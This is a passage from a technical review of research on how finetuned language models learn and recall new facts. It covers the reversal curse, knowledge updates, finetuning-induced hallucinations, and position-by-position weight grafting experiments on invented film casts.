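Saito and colleagues studied the same gap sentence by sentence. They collected the summary sections of Wikipedia articles in the "2023" category and had GPT-3.5 write questions from one sentence at a time, so they knew which sentence held each answer. They finetuned the chat versions of Llama 2 for about 100 epochs on 2,385 film articles, mixed with questions about 1,785 of them. They then tested the models on 1,590 questions about 500 of the other articles, which the models had seen in training without any questions.

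The results below show accuracy by the position of the sentence containing the answer. "Noised" means training with some input tokens replaced by random ones, while the model still has to predict the original text.

| Model and training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, standard | 40.9% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| 7B, noised | 60.1% | 26.9% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
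| 70B, standard | 65.3% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 27.8% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| 70B, noised | 70.8% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 39.5% | 38.0% | 36.0% |

Part of the drop in accuracy after the first sentence may occur because opening sentences tend to contain simple facts, such as who made the film or when, while later sentences can be harder to ask about. To control for this, Saito and colleagues moved the first sentence of every article to a later position, finetuned a new model on the altered articles, and asked the same questions about that sentence. Under standard training, accuracy still fell considerably for all three model sizes when the sentence was in the middle or near the end. With noised training, the 70B model lost less than 2%.

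Perplexity helps to explain the result. On the complete articles it was almost exactly 1 in every model, wherever the moved sentence stood. Saito and colleagues then measured it on that sentence alone, without the text that had preceded it in training. Perplexity was higher the later the sentence had appeared, and it rose most steeply with standard training. The model had learned to produce the sentence as a continuation of the ones before it. Noise makes those earlier tokens less reliable, so the model has to learn to predict the fact from varying context. Doubling the length of standard training mostly improved answers about facts in the first position, which again suggests that the models don't simply need more repetition of the same text.

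Li and Goyal (2025) later found, in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, that perplexity also doesn't predict which facts a model will recall. They finetuned models on news articles and found that perplexity was the same for articles behind correctly answered questions as for those behind wrongly answered ones. This is compatible with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who compared stages of training rather than documents within a trained model. Together, the results mean that low loss is needed for good recall, but an experimenter can't use it to choose which facts to investigate.

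A finetuned model can use different associations at the last token of a training passage than at the last token of a question, which complicates finding where it recalls a fact. The model may produce "Jennifer Lame" by continuing a memorized passage, so a researcher who intervenes on that passage would find where the model recites the text rather than where it recalls the name from the film's title. Testing recall from the title requires a prompt without the surrounding sentences.

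### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also fail to recall a fact when a question presents its two halves in the opposite order from the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this the reversal curse in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated names and descriptions of fictional celebrities for their dataset, and the experimenters paired them at random. One training sentence reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in half the dataset, and the description always came first in the other half, which covered different people.

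Given a description of the director of *A Journey Through Time*, the finetuned model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word, though a person who had read the sentence about Barrington could name the director. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama scored 0% on one such reversed task.

The same paper found that the failure depends on the training objective. GLM, which has a different objective from Llama, scored about 80% on the task that Llama failed completely. Finetuning Llama with a modified objective then raised its score by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, changed the text instead. They train the model on every passage twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The sentence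 about Barrington would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", from which the model can learn to predict the director from the film. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They point out that more ordinary data wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

The reversal curse is a property of standard next-token training, and transformers can store a fact in both directions if the training encourages it. For a model trained in the standard way, a pathway from subject to object is evidence about that direction only. For example, a film article's cast list might name the lead actor first and the co-star third, so a prompt that names the co-star and asks for the lead runs against the order of the text. A model that fails on this prompt may still have learned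 something about the cast. Ovadia and colleagues expected paraphrases to reduce the problem by presenting facts in more arrangements, but did not test this.

### Questions that do not name the subject

The questions in the studies described so far mention the subject of the fact. Li and Goyal also asked questions that require the new fact but don't mention its subject, which they call indirect probes. They call their collection of documents and questions the Knowledge Update Playground.

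The experimenters started from 1,000 real people, companies, festivals and other entities. For each, they had GPT-4o invent a change to a fact the tested models already knew and write five news articles reporting it. Because the articles are fictitious, the test remains usable for models with later cutoffs, but it doesn't test recall of real post-cutoff events. To imitate a realistic stream of news, the experimenters mixed in about 48 recent real articles per entity, for a total of some 56 million tokens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for one epoch, with far less repetition than in the work on Wikipedia films.

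On direct multiple-choice questions, Llama picked the new fact over three misleading alternatives 14.2% of the time before training and 20.0% after. The starting score is below chance because the alternatives often looked more plausible than the truth. The trained model scored 41.5% when it first wrote down what it remembered about the subject. Li and Goyal improved on this by putting a passage the model had written about an entity before each training article about that entity. Llama then reached 60.7% and Mistral 71.0%. Both models scored 93.0% with retrieved passages in the prompt.

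These scores fall once the old fact is among the options. Even with the new method, Llama chose the update 45.1% of the time and the outdated fact 45.4%. After ordinary training, it chose the update 17.3% of the time and the outdated fact 67.2%, again with written recollection. A model can therefore pick a new fact from a list of decoys and still choose the one it learned in pretraining when both are listed.

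Models can answer a question correctly without accurately recalling the article. Li and Goyal read 100 of the models' written recollections, all from questions that the models had answered correctly. A quarter only copied or rephrased the options. Where the models added remembered details, the articles supported 58% of them, and the models had invented the rest. In one example, a model recalled a coach's suspension over a match against Scotland in a 2025 tournament, but the match was against South Korea and the tournament was in 2026.

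The answer to each indirect question is a list. In one invented update, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all private sponsorship. The corresponding question is which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, and a trained model listed the festival first. Li and Goyal wrote 60 such questions by hand, using only updates that both models had identified correctly in the direct test. Across the two models and three training methods, 0.3–3.0% of the answers reflected the new fact, and 78–85% reflected the old one.

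Sixty questions is a small sample, and missing knowledge doesn't explain all the failures, since even with the correct article in the prompt, the answers reflected the new fact only 69.6% of the time. Still, the drop from 69.6% to 3% at best is large, and the festival example suggests one possible cause. If finetuning has taught the model to add "no private sponsors" to the residual stream at the festival's name, the model can do so only after the name is in the text, when it has already listed the festival. Writing down memories first might have put the name in the text in time, but the models did this in the indirect test too and still rarely reflected the new fact. The answers alone can't distinguish this explanation from another that fits equally well: the articles lead from the festival to its sponsors, while the question leads from a sponsor to its festivals, as in the reversal curse.

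### Recognising a fact before producing it

In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is in the prompt, whereas a model that completes a sentence has to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured how far these two abilities come apart during finetuning. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight models from four families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on the paraphrases only. At every epoch they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one, and to reject a wrong one. They scored recognition as

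$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{accepts the right answer}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{rejects a wrong answer})$$

so that a model which accepts everything gets 50%.

For part of training, each of the eight models could judge proposed answers well above chance but could hardly ever produce a correct one itself. The ability to produce answers usually caught up with more training, sooner in larger models, but in one of the smallest it never did. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it couldn't be used to tell when the gap opened or closed. The models reasoned before answering, and another language model graded the answers, so these results don't describe the immediate next-token prediction that location studies examine.

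The order of events agrees with what Gekhman and colleagues found with their probe, which could pick out correct answers that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no decision involves far fewer alternatives than producing a name. Another is that the yes-or-no prompt contains both halves of the fact, so an association in either direction may be enough to recognise it. A researcher who traced recall in a yes-or-no question might then find a mechanism that plays no part when the model has to supply the name.

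Davidson and colleagues also changed facts the models had already learned, replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one. When asked to judge whether an answer was correct, they accepted both, presumably because no training sentence stated that the old answer was now false. New facts seem to have fared better here than in Li and Goyal's experiments, where models usually still favoured outdated answers. This could be because Davidson and colleagues replaced facts they had recently taught the models, using short sentences that each state the fact, whereas Li and Goyal's new facts had to compete with associations from pretraining and appeared inside news articles used only once in training.

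Outside researchers can't control the training data of larger commercial models, so Davidson and colleagues compared facts with different amounts of press coverage. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answers for the oldest and least covered facts. With more coverage they could recognise the answers, and with still more they could also produce them. Other differences between the three kinds of fact could have affected the results, but the comparison suggests that the gap between recognising and producing answers isn't confined to small models.

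### Wrong answers caused by training on new facts

Finetuning on unknown facts can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. These errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible but made-up statements. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that the tendency to hallucinate grows with the share of unknown facts in the finetuning data.

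Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied the effect with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on the biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then finetuned it on questions and answers about 1,000 of those 2,000 and kept the other 1,000 for testing. They finetuned the comparison models in the same way, except that the questions about one attribute, such as the university, were about people whose biographies had not been in the training. Any loss of accuracy on the test people relative to the first model is therefore due to the unfamiliar facts.

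In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Dang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 56.4 points on questions about the same attribute as the unknown facts. It fell by only 1.1 points on questions about the other three attributes, probably because the finetuning data still included known facts about them. On real questions based on Wikidata, the loss was 9.2 points. If the experimenters kept some known facts about the affected attribute, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated, but if they removed all the known ones, even a few unknown facts lowered accuracy considerably.

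Dang and colleagues propose a mechanism based on attention. Just before the model produces the first token of an answer, attention heads in the middle and later layers attend to the person's name. Training on unfamiliar people weakened this attention, and the more it weakened, the more errors the model made. They argue that the model relies instead on the rest of the question, such as the words "university" and "study", and produces an answer that would suit anyone. This would make sense, because an unfamiliar name doesn't help predict the answer during training.

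Two interventions support the account. The first added a penalty during training that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values, which substantially reduced errors on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. The second moved known facts to the end of the training data. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy and attention to names both recovered, and accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in shuffled order worked less well. The recovery extended to attributes that the known facts didn't cover, so the model was not simply relearning specific answers.

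In the penalty experiment, however, accuracy on the Wikidata questions improved even though attention to the names fell further than it did without the penalty. Changes in attention do seem to cause errors, but the total attention weight on the name, which doesn't measure what the heads copy from it, can't fully explain them.

The errors spread mainly through shared wording, and shared meaning made little difference. Dang and colleagues varied the wording and meaning of their reasoning tasks. Training on unknown facts lowered scores on the original task by 25.6 points. On similarly worded variants, scores fell by 18.8 points when the meaning was the same and 16.6 when it was different. On differently worded variants, they fell by 6.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. Most of these experiments used a small model and question-and-answer training, but Dang and colleagues checked the main results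 on models of up to 32 billion parameters and report similar errors after training on documents.

This matters for deciding between enrichment and the recall pathway. In the pretrained models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention from the last token to the subject retrieved the answer. If finetuning weakens that route and teaches the model to respond to the wording of the question, finetuned weights at the last token could make several names from the training data more probable, regardless of whom the prompt mentions. Under a measure such as top-5 accuracy, some of these names would count as successful recall. Checking whether the correct co-star ranks above the co-stars of other actors in the same data would address this problem.

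### What a correct answer shows about location

If a finetuned model correctly completes "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and the experimenter has ruled out a lucky guess, then finetuning has taught the model enough to produce the name from this prompt. But the experimenter can't tell from the completion alone whether the model used enrichment at "Pitt" or retrieval at "with", because both would produce the same name.

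Varying the prompt only partly narrows down where the model recalls a fact. If the same model fails on "The new film pairs Brad Pitt with", it may be retrieving the co-star at the last token, in response to a phrase familiar from training. Or the co-star may be present at "Pitt" in both prompts, with later attention heads fetching it only after the familiar phrase. Success on many wordings is also ambiguous. Enrichment would explain it, because the vector at "Pitt" is the same whatever comes after it, but a recall pathway trained on many wordings could also explain it.

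Location experiments still require the model to answer correctly. In the 7B model that Saito and colleagues trained in the standard way, facts from the opening sentence were about four times as likely to meet this requirement as those from the fourth sentence onwards. With natural text, such experiments would therefore overrepresent the facts that an article introduces first, next to the film's title, which are also the facts presented most like a template. A mechanism that holds for them might not hold for a fact in the middle of the paragraph, such as the editor's name, which the model can recite as part of the text but not give in answer to a question.

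Both pathways give the same answer to the same prompt, so even a well-chosen set of questions can't separate them. To do that, an experimenter has to apply the finetuned weights at the actor's name but not at the last token, or the reverse, and check whether the model still names the co-star.

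## Swapping weights by token position in models taught invented film facts

Nief and colleagues designed their method to change a model's operations without overwriting the information those operations receive. They run a prompt through the pretrained model but, at chosen token positions, use weights from its finetuned copy. The first matrix they replace receives the same input as it would in the pretrained model, so any difference in its output must come from the change in its weights. Later components receive altered inputs, so when the right answer appears, we can credit the replaced weights as a group but not any single matrix.

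### From a fixed mask to one that changes with the token

The simplest way to combine two copies of a model is static grafting, which builds a single new model with some weights from each. A mask γ holds a 0 or a 1 for every parameter i, and the grafted model has the parameters

$$\theta_i^{\text{graft}} = (1-\gamma_i)\,\theta_i^{\text{pre}} + \gamma_i\,\theta_i^{\text{ft}}$$

where "pre" stands for the pretrained model and "ft" for the finetuned one. A parameter keeps its pretrained value where the mask is 0 and takes its finetuned value where the mask is 1. Panigrahi and colleagues introduced this in 2023, in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. As Nief and colleagues describe that work, it learned a sparse mask, meaning one with few ones, that was enough to recover the finetuned model's performance on benchmarks of language understanding. The models were encoder-only,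 a type that reads a whole text at once and does not continue it word by word.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues trained one fixed, compact binary mask over the weights that the related editing methods ROME and MEMIT had changed. The mask undid 80% of the edits in its training set and over 70% of those in a separate test set, so edits to different facts seem to depend on a shared subset of weights.

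Such a mask doesn't distinguish between token positions, so a static graft of one feedforward network is active at both "Pitt" and "with". If the model then produces the co-star's name, we know which matrices matter, but not whether they contribute through enrichment or recall.

Dynamic weight grafting gives the mask a second index, the token position t. For each weight matrix c,

$$\theta_c^{\text{graft}}(t) = \big(1-\gamma_c(t)\big)\,\theta_c^{\text{pre}} + \gamma_c(t)\,\theta_c^{\text{ft}}$$

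The experimenters choose these masks by hand before the run, which avoids the weakness Wang and Veitch found in edits whose content comes from an optimiser.

The algorithm processes the prompt one token at a time:

1. Load the pretrained weights and start with an empty store of keys and values.
2. At position t, replace every matrix whose mask is 1 there by its finetuned counterpart.
3. Run the model on that token alone. In each layer, attention reads the stored keys and values of the earlier positions, then adds those of position t to the store.
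4. Restore the pretrained weights, move to the next position and repeat. After the last token, read off the probabilities of the next one.

Language models already keep such a store, the KV cache, to avoid recomputing earlier positions whenever they generate a word. In a grafted run it has another use, because it preserves what each earlier token's own weights computed. For one attention head, with x for the normalised vector that enters it and a superscript for the position whose weights are in use,

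$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i\,Q^{(i)}) \cdot (x_j\,K^{(j)})}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j\,V^{(j)}\Big)\, O^{(i)}$$

Suppose only the actor's name gets finetuned weights. At "with", position 7, the model uses the pretrained query to set how much it reads from the name and the pretrained O matrix to write the result, but the keys and values it reads from positions 1 and 2 were computed with the finetuned weights.

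A graft at the name therefore covers slightly more than enrichment in the strict sense. It includes any fact that the finetuned feedforward networks add to the vector at "Pitt", but also the finetuned value matrices, which might extract the co-star from a vector that the pretrained model would have produced anyway. A graft of all the matrices at the name can't separate the two effects.

A graft could also fail for a reason unrelated to where the fact is. Finetuning may shift the internal vectors so far that pretrained queries no longer match finetuned keys, and the mixed model would then produce nonsense or default to common words. A successful graft is therefore easier to interpret than a failed one.

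### Invented films and four small models

The experimenters made three sets of 1,000 film records. In the first, the films are invented and the actors are real people with Wikipedia pages. In the second, the actors are invented too. The third shuffles real films and real actors, so that Keanu Reeves, for example, stars in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. The experimenters used a fake-name generator for the invented titles and actors, and drew the genre, release year and earnings at random. They left out actors with "Jr." in their names because models split those names into tokens inconsistently, and the experiment requires knowing where each name ends.

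Each record went into five sentence patterns that imitate short articles and five intended for questions and answers, which makes about 10,000 training examples per set. In an article pattern, the first actor might have "starred in" the film "with" the second, followed by the year, the genre and the city where the story takes place. The question-and-answer group includes questions but also plain sentences, such as an announcement that a new movie stars the two actors. In the patterns that Nief and colleagues print, the first actor always comes before the co-star. The test prompts keep this order, with the co-star as the answer, so the reversal curse doesn't interfere.

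They finetuned four models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Training updated all the weights and ran for ten epochs, after which the experimenters kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out examples. A model could therefore meet the same cast up to a hundred times, in ten different wordings. (A milder training recipe gives a similar pattern with weaker results for single positions.)

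The first of the two test prompts, called the headline, has the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The second asks who starred in a movie with the actor and then begins the answer with "An actor named". Neither prompt mentions the film's title, so only the actor's name indicates which record is meant.

The results were similar for all three sets of films, which surprised the experimenters. The pretrained model has no stored associations for the names of invented actors. For real actors in shuffled casts, it may have a competing association, since it could already know who appears in *The Departed*. Recall at the last token evidently doesn't need a rich representation of the actor, and a vector that identifies the name seems to be enough. The result for shuffled casts differs from that of Li and Goyal, whose models usually recalled the outdated facts, but those models saw each news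 article only once.

The results below are for real actors in invented films.

### Eight ways to mix the two models

In position grafting, each token position gets either all the finetuned weights or none of them. The main prompt has three blocks: the name "Brad Pitt", the words "starred in a movie", and the last token, "with". The experiment covers all eight combinations of blocks with and without the finetuned weights.

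| Weights at "Brad Pitt" | Weights at "starred in a movie" | Weights at "with" | Is the co-star among the top five tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained | pretrained | pretrained | almost never |
| finetuned | finetuned | finetuned | 100% in Gemma |
| finetuned | pretrained | pretrained | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| pretrained | pretrained | finetuned | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
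| finetuned | pretrained | finetuned | nearly as often as in the finetuned model, for all four models |
| pretrained | finetuned | pretrained | almost never, for all four models |
| pretrained | finetuned | finetuned | in none of four sampled outputs from Llama |
| finetuned | finetuned | pretrained | almost never, except in GPT-2 XL |

The 53% for Gemma appears in the paper's current version, while the 100% and the 28% come from an earlier one. None of these figures has error bars. If each percentage is based on all 1,000 films, sampling error is about 1.6 points at 53%, but that doesn't include how much the result would vary if the same model were finetuned again.

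The first two rows are the baselines. Without any finetuned weights the model can only guess, and with all of them the right token is always among Gemma's top five predictions.

In the third row, the model processes "Brad" and "Pitt" with finetuned weights, stores their keys and values, and uses pretrained weights from "starred" onwards. If the model then outputs the co-star's name, the finetuned weights must have made that information available at the actor's name. Pretrained attention heads, which have had no training on these films, must then have moved it to the last token, either directly or through the words between. GPT-2 XL outputs the co-star's name for 28% of the prompts. Mechanisms learned in pretraining can therefore retrieve a newly learned fact, which fits Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment followed by extraction.

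The fourth row reverses this. The model uses the pretrained weights up to "movie" and the finetuned weights only at the last token, "with". No vector, key or value from those first six positions can contain the new co-star, apart from what the pretrained model could have guessed. In Gemma, the correct token still reaches the top five for 53% of the prompts, and whatever part of that 53% is true recall must come from the finetuned weights at "with". Activation patching couldn't have shown this, because attention might have copied the name from an earlier finetuned position.

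Using finetuned weights at both the name and the last token restores almost the whole effect of finetuning in every model. The four words between them, "starred in a movie", run with pretrained weights, so finetuning's changes to how the model processes them add little to the answer once the other two positions use finetuned weights. The result also shows that pretrained and finetuned weights can work together in a single run, because the model switches to pretrained weights after the name and back to finetuned weights before the last token.

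The opposite arrangement, with finetuned weights in the middle block only, recalls almost none of the facts. By "movie", the model has read the actor's name and most of the relation, so in principle it could retrieve the co-star there, and the pretrained weights at the last token could then copy the name, but the results show almost no sign of this. The outputs printed for GPT-2 XL suggest that the mixed model still works normally as a language model. For all five sampled prompts, the most probable next token is "her" or "his", with "the", "fellow" and common first names further down. These are sensible continuations of "starred in a movie with", though the right name is outside the top ten in every case.

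### Whether each position is necessary

In their introduction, Nief and colleagues call the enrichment and recall pathways "necessary *and* sufficient" for completing the relation. In their discussion, they state more carefully that either position can be sufficient and at least one is necessary. They likewise write in the ICLR abstract that models need both pathways in some cases and only one in others.

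The near-zero score for the middle block supports only the claim that the model needs finetuned weights on the name, the last token, or both. That condition removes them from both positions at once, so the answer would fail in any of these cases. To test whether one position is necessary, we have to remove the finetuned weights from that position alone, as the last two rows of the table do.

On this prompt, finetuned weights at the last token, "with", are almost always necessary in Gemma, Llama and Pythia. These models almost never produce the co-star when "with" alone has pretrained weights and the six positions before it have finetuned ones. Using finetuned weights only at the name is unlikely to do much better, unless the finetuned middle words interfere. The claim that enrichment can be sufficient on this prompt therefore depends mainly on GPT-2 XL, where it holds for only a little more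 than a quarter of the facts.

The first entity (the name) is a different matter. In Gemma the last token succeeds for 53% of the prompts without it, so for those facts the name doesn't need finetuned weights. We can also put a lower limit on the share of facts that require both positions. Write A for the accuracy of each graft. A fact that the model recalls with both positions grafted, but with neither alone, needs both, and since the facts recalled from one position can't outnumber the sum of the two single scores,

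$$\text{share needing both} \;\ge\; A_{\text{name + last}} - A_{\text{name}} - A_{\text{last}}$$

For Gemma, the first term is close to 100%, the last is 53%, and the middle one is presumably near zero for the reason just given. By this estimate, somewhat less than half of Gemma's facts need both positions, and most of the others need only the last token. Different facts in the same model, learned from the same patterns, seem to depend on different positions, so neither an OR gate nor an AND gate describes Gemma as a whole.

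It is unclear why one fact needs enrichment while another with the same wording does not. The records differ in the actor, the co-star and the random details, and the published averages don't show which of these matters. The difference may be one of degree. The last token might hold some evidence for every co-star, enough to lift some names into the top five but leave others just below it, with enrichment adding the rest. A cut-off at rank five would then make a continuous difference look like two kinds of fact.

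In all four printed examples of Llama's outputs with pretrained weights at the name and finetuned weights everywhere else, the target misses the top five. In one, the target "Lindsay" ranks sixth with a probability of 0.024, just behind "Alexander" at 0.025. In the other three, the target is outside the top ten. Four examples are too few to estimate accuracy, but they are a reason to be careful about the idea that Llama can generally do without finetuned weights at the first entity, even though that entity's last token is one of the two strong positions.

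If the model fails when pretrained weights replace the finetuned ones at the last token, the finetuned weights there may be necessary for recalling the co-star, or only for answering in the expected form. The pretrained weights lack the co-star's name, but they also haven't been trained to predict an actor's name after "starred in a movie with". The right name could therefore be available at "Pitt" and still rank below "a", "the" and "her", which are likely continuations in ordinary sentences. To separate these explanations, the last token's weights would have to come from a model that has learned the sentence patterns from other films.

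### GPT-2 XL without the last token

GPT-2 XL is the exception to the rule about the last token, because it does much better than the other three models when every position except the last uses the finetuned weights. One obvious reason is enrichment at the name, since GPT-2 XL seems to have the strongest enrichment pathway of the four. Nief and colleagues also suggest that the model might retrieve the co-star at the words between the name and the last token, in which case the pretrained weights at "with" would only have to copy it.

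The eight conditions limit this idea somewhat. Finetuned weights in the middle block alone almost never succeed in GPT-2 XL, so the middle words can't be retrieving the co-star from an unenriched name in a form that the pretrained last token can use. If they contribute, they must work on a name that finetuned weights have already processed. A large gain from using finetuned weights on both the name and the middle block, rather than on the name alone, would mean that GPT-2 XL assembles the fact in stages along the sentence. If there were no gain, enrichment alone would explain its success.

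The experiment treats the four middle words of the seven-token example as a unit, so it can't separate the effect of "starred" from that of "movie". A further experiment could graft these words one at a time. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign one of two models to each position in the example. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible grafts grows very quickly and that they explored only a small part of them. They leave the alternative pathway in GPT-2 XL and Pythia for later work.

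The four models divide into two pairs:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Encoding of position | Recall at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | learned, absolute | weak |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 | rotary | weak |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 2.2 billion | 18 | rotary | strong |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 16 | rotary | strong |

Nief and colleagues suspect that the newer models, Gemma and Llama, have more expressive attention, which lets the last token retrieve a co-star even from a name that finetuned weights haven't processed. They also mention that GPT-2 XL's enrichment could be stronger because it has more layers. Both suggestions fit the table, but so would several others, because the pairs also differ in normalisation, activation functions and training data. Recall at the last token is strong in the two models with the fewest layers and weak in the two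 with the most, so the effects of age and depth can't be separated with only four models.

We can at least discount size as the explanation, since the smallest of the four models, Llama, has strong recall and the largest, Pythia, does not. All four are far smaller than current commercial systems, and we can't tell from the table which of the two patterns a much larger model would follow.

### Other final words and prompts that name the film

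The headline prompt ends in "with", which is also the preposition that belongs to the relation, since someone stars in a movie *with* someone. The finetuned weights might therefore act on the word "with" wherever it appears, rather than on whichever token comes last. To test this, the second prompt ends in "An actor named", so its last token is neither the relation nor a preposition attached to it. The results were similar, with the last token again responsible for retrieval.

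This rules out a mechanism tied to prepositions, but not one tied to familiar phrases. One training pattern puts "An actor named" directly before the co-star, so a model could have learned separately that a co-star follows "with" and that one follows "named". Testing for a mechanism that depends on position alone would require a prompt whose final words never came before a co-star in training.

The second prompt also changes what information is available at the actor's name. In the headline, the name comes first, so the model processes it without any information about the rest of the sentence. In the question, the words about starring in a movie come before the name, so attention at "Pitt" can already read the relation. Finetuned weights there could retrieve the specific fact needed to answer the question, and the model would then only have to move the answer to the end of the prompt. A successful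 graft at the name on such a prompt would be weaker evidence for enrichment in the original sense, where the model adds facts about an entity before processing the words that determine which fact is needed.

In a further test, the experimenters included the film's title in the prompt. For one of the invented records, such a prompt would be "Tom Cruise starred in *Difficult Pair* with". The title is a second place where the model could store or look up the cast. It is in some ways a better place than Tom Cruise's name, because the title was invented for a single record while his name has many older associations. In several training patterns, the title is also closer to the co-star's name than the first actor's name is.

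Grafting finetuned weights at the title alone didn't recover the finetuned model's performance. Grafting them at both the title and the last token worked better than grafting them at the last token alone, while grafting them at the title and the first actor gave inconsistent results across models. So finetuned weights at the title help, but mainly when the last token has them too. This resembles the facts in Gemma that require both positions, with the title in place of the actor.

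The combination of name and last token therefore applies only to prompts that mention one entity. When a prompt mentions two, enrichment can apparently happen at either, so an experimenter who grafts weights only at the first entity could miss part of it. This is a minor complication with invented headlines but a more serious one with encyclopedia text, where the film's title is usually the main subject.

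### Counting the fifth-ranked token as correct

All these results count an answer as correct if the right token is among the model's top k predictions, with k set to five. Nief and colleagues suggest that mixing weights that hold the fact with weights that do not keeps the predictions close to those the model would make for text in general, so frequent words such as "the" move to the top. Other values of k change the scores but not the overall pattern. Nief and colleagues also report the average rank of the correct token.

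The rule matters most for grafts at the name. In the earlier Gemma example, with finetuned weights only at the actor's name, "Robert" ranks fourth, behind three articles. Excluding the articles and rescaling raises its probability from 0.016 to about 0.04. Top-1 accuracy would count this as a failure, even though the model's most probable name is the right one. That would be misleading in a test of enrichment, because the pretrained weights at the last token determine whether a name comes next at all.

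"Robert" is also a very common name. GPT-2 XL with finetuned weights only in the middle block, a setup in which recall fails almost completely, gives it a probability of 0.019 for one sampled prompt and 0.013 for another, though neither film has a co-star named Robert. These numbers aren't directly comparable because they come from a different model, but they show that a common first name can get a probability of this size without any memory of the film. The pretrained model's near-zero score shows that such luck is rare across the whole test.

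For grafts at the last token the problem is different. The sampled outputs for Gemma, with finetuned weights at that position only, are as follows:

| Correct token | Its probability | Its rank | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth | 0.040 | 4 | Julie, 0.495 |
| Uta | 0.008 | 5 | John, 0.901 |
| Jennifer | 0.706 | 1 | Jennifer, 0.706 |
| Marcia | 0.017 | below 10 | John, 0.152 |
| Heather | 0.035 | 2 | "Ly", 0.916 |

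The model gets four of the five right by the top-5 rule and one by the top-1 rule. The lists no longer contain articles and consist almost entirely of names and fragments of names, so the model is no longer uncertain about what kind of word comes next. In two of the four successes it puts more than 90% of its probability on a wrong answer, so the argument about common words doesn't justify counting these two as correct. The unusualness of the names can justify it. An ordinary model would hardly rank "Uta" fifth, so finetuning must have raised its rank.

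But finetuning may have raised it for every actor. The same unusual names recur across the five lists, although each list belongs to a different co-star. "Elle" and "Stephen" are each in the top ten for three of the prompts, and "Tyne", "Hilary", "Rosemary" and "Chelsea" each for two. Finetuned weights at the last token seem to promote a set of names from the training data regardless of whom the prompt mentions, as we would expect from Dang and colleagues' work on hallucinations.

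It is hard to estimate how much of Gemma's 53% comes from this. If the promoted set is small, it can account for only a small part, since most of the correct co-stars would be outside it. In the third example, a probability of 0.706 for "Jennifer" looks like true recall. A better control than the pretrained model would be a model finetuned on the same sentence patterns with the actors paired differently. The pretrained model's near-zero score can't serve as the control because its weights don't promote these names. The model with different pairings would promote the same names at the last token without having learned the original pairings, so the difference between its score and the 53% would measure recall of those pairings.

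Nief and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what the models can retrieve, since a differently worded prompt might bring out a fact that this one misses. That is a fair description of the models' knowledge, but top-5 accuracy can understate or overstate what one token position contributes. It can miss a co-star who is available at the actor's name but ranks below words like "her" and "the". It can also overstate the last token's contribution by counting a co-star whose name finetuning has made more likely after any actor.

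## How the wording and variety of training text affect where a fact is stored

Nief and colleagues' four models learned from the same ten sentence patterns but still differed in where they recalled the facts, so the location of recall depends partly on the model. To test whether it also depends on the text, we need to train one model on the same facts written in different ways. Several groups have done this, but they measured the results with questions and probes instead of position grafts, so we have to infer what their findings mean for enrichment and the recall pathway.

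### One biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence follows a pattern drawn at random from about 50. In the simplest version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence. Later sentences start with a pronoun, as in "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms."

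They trained small transformers from scratch on only these biographies, mostly using GPT-2's architecture with 124 million parameters. They then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but whose questions were not.

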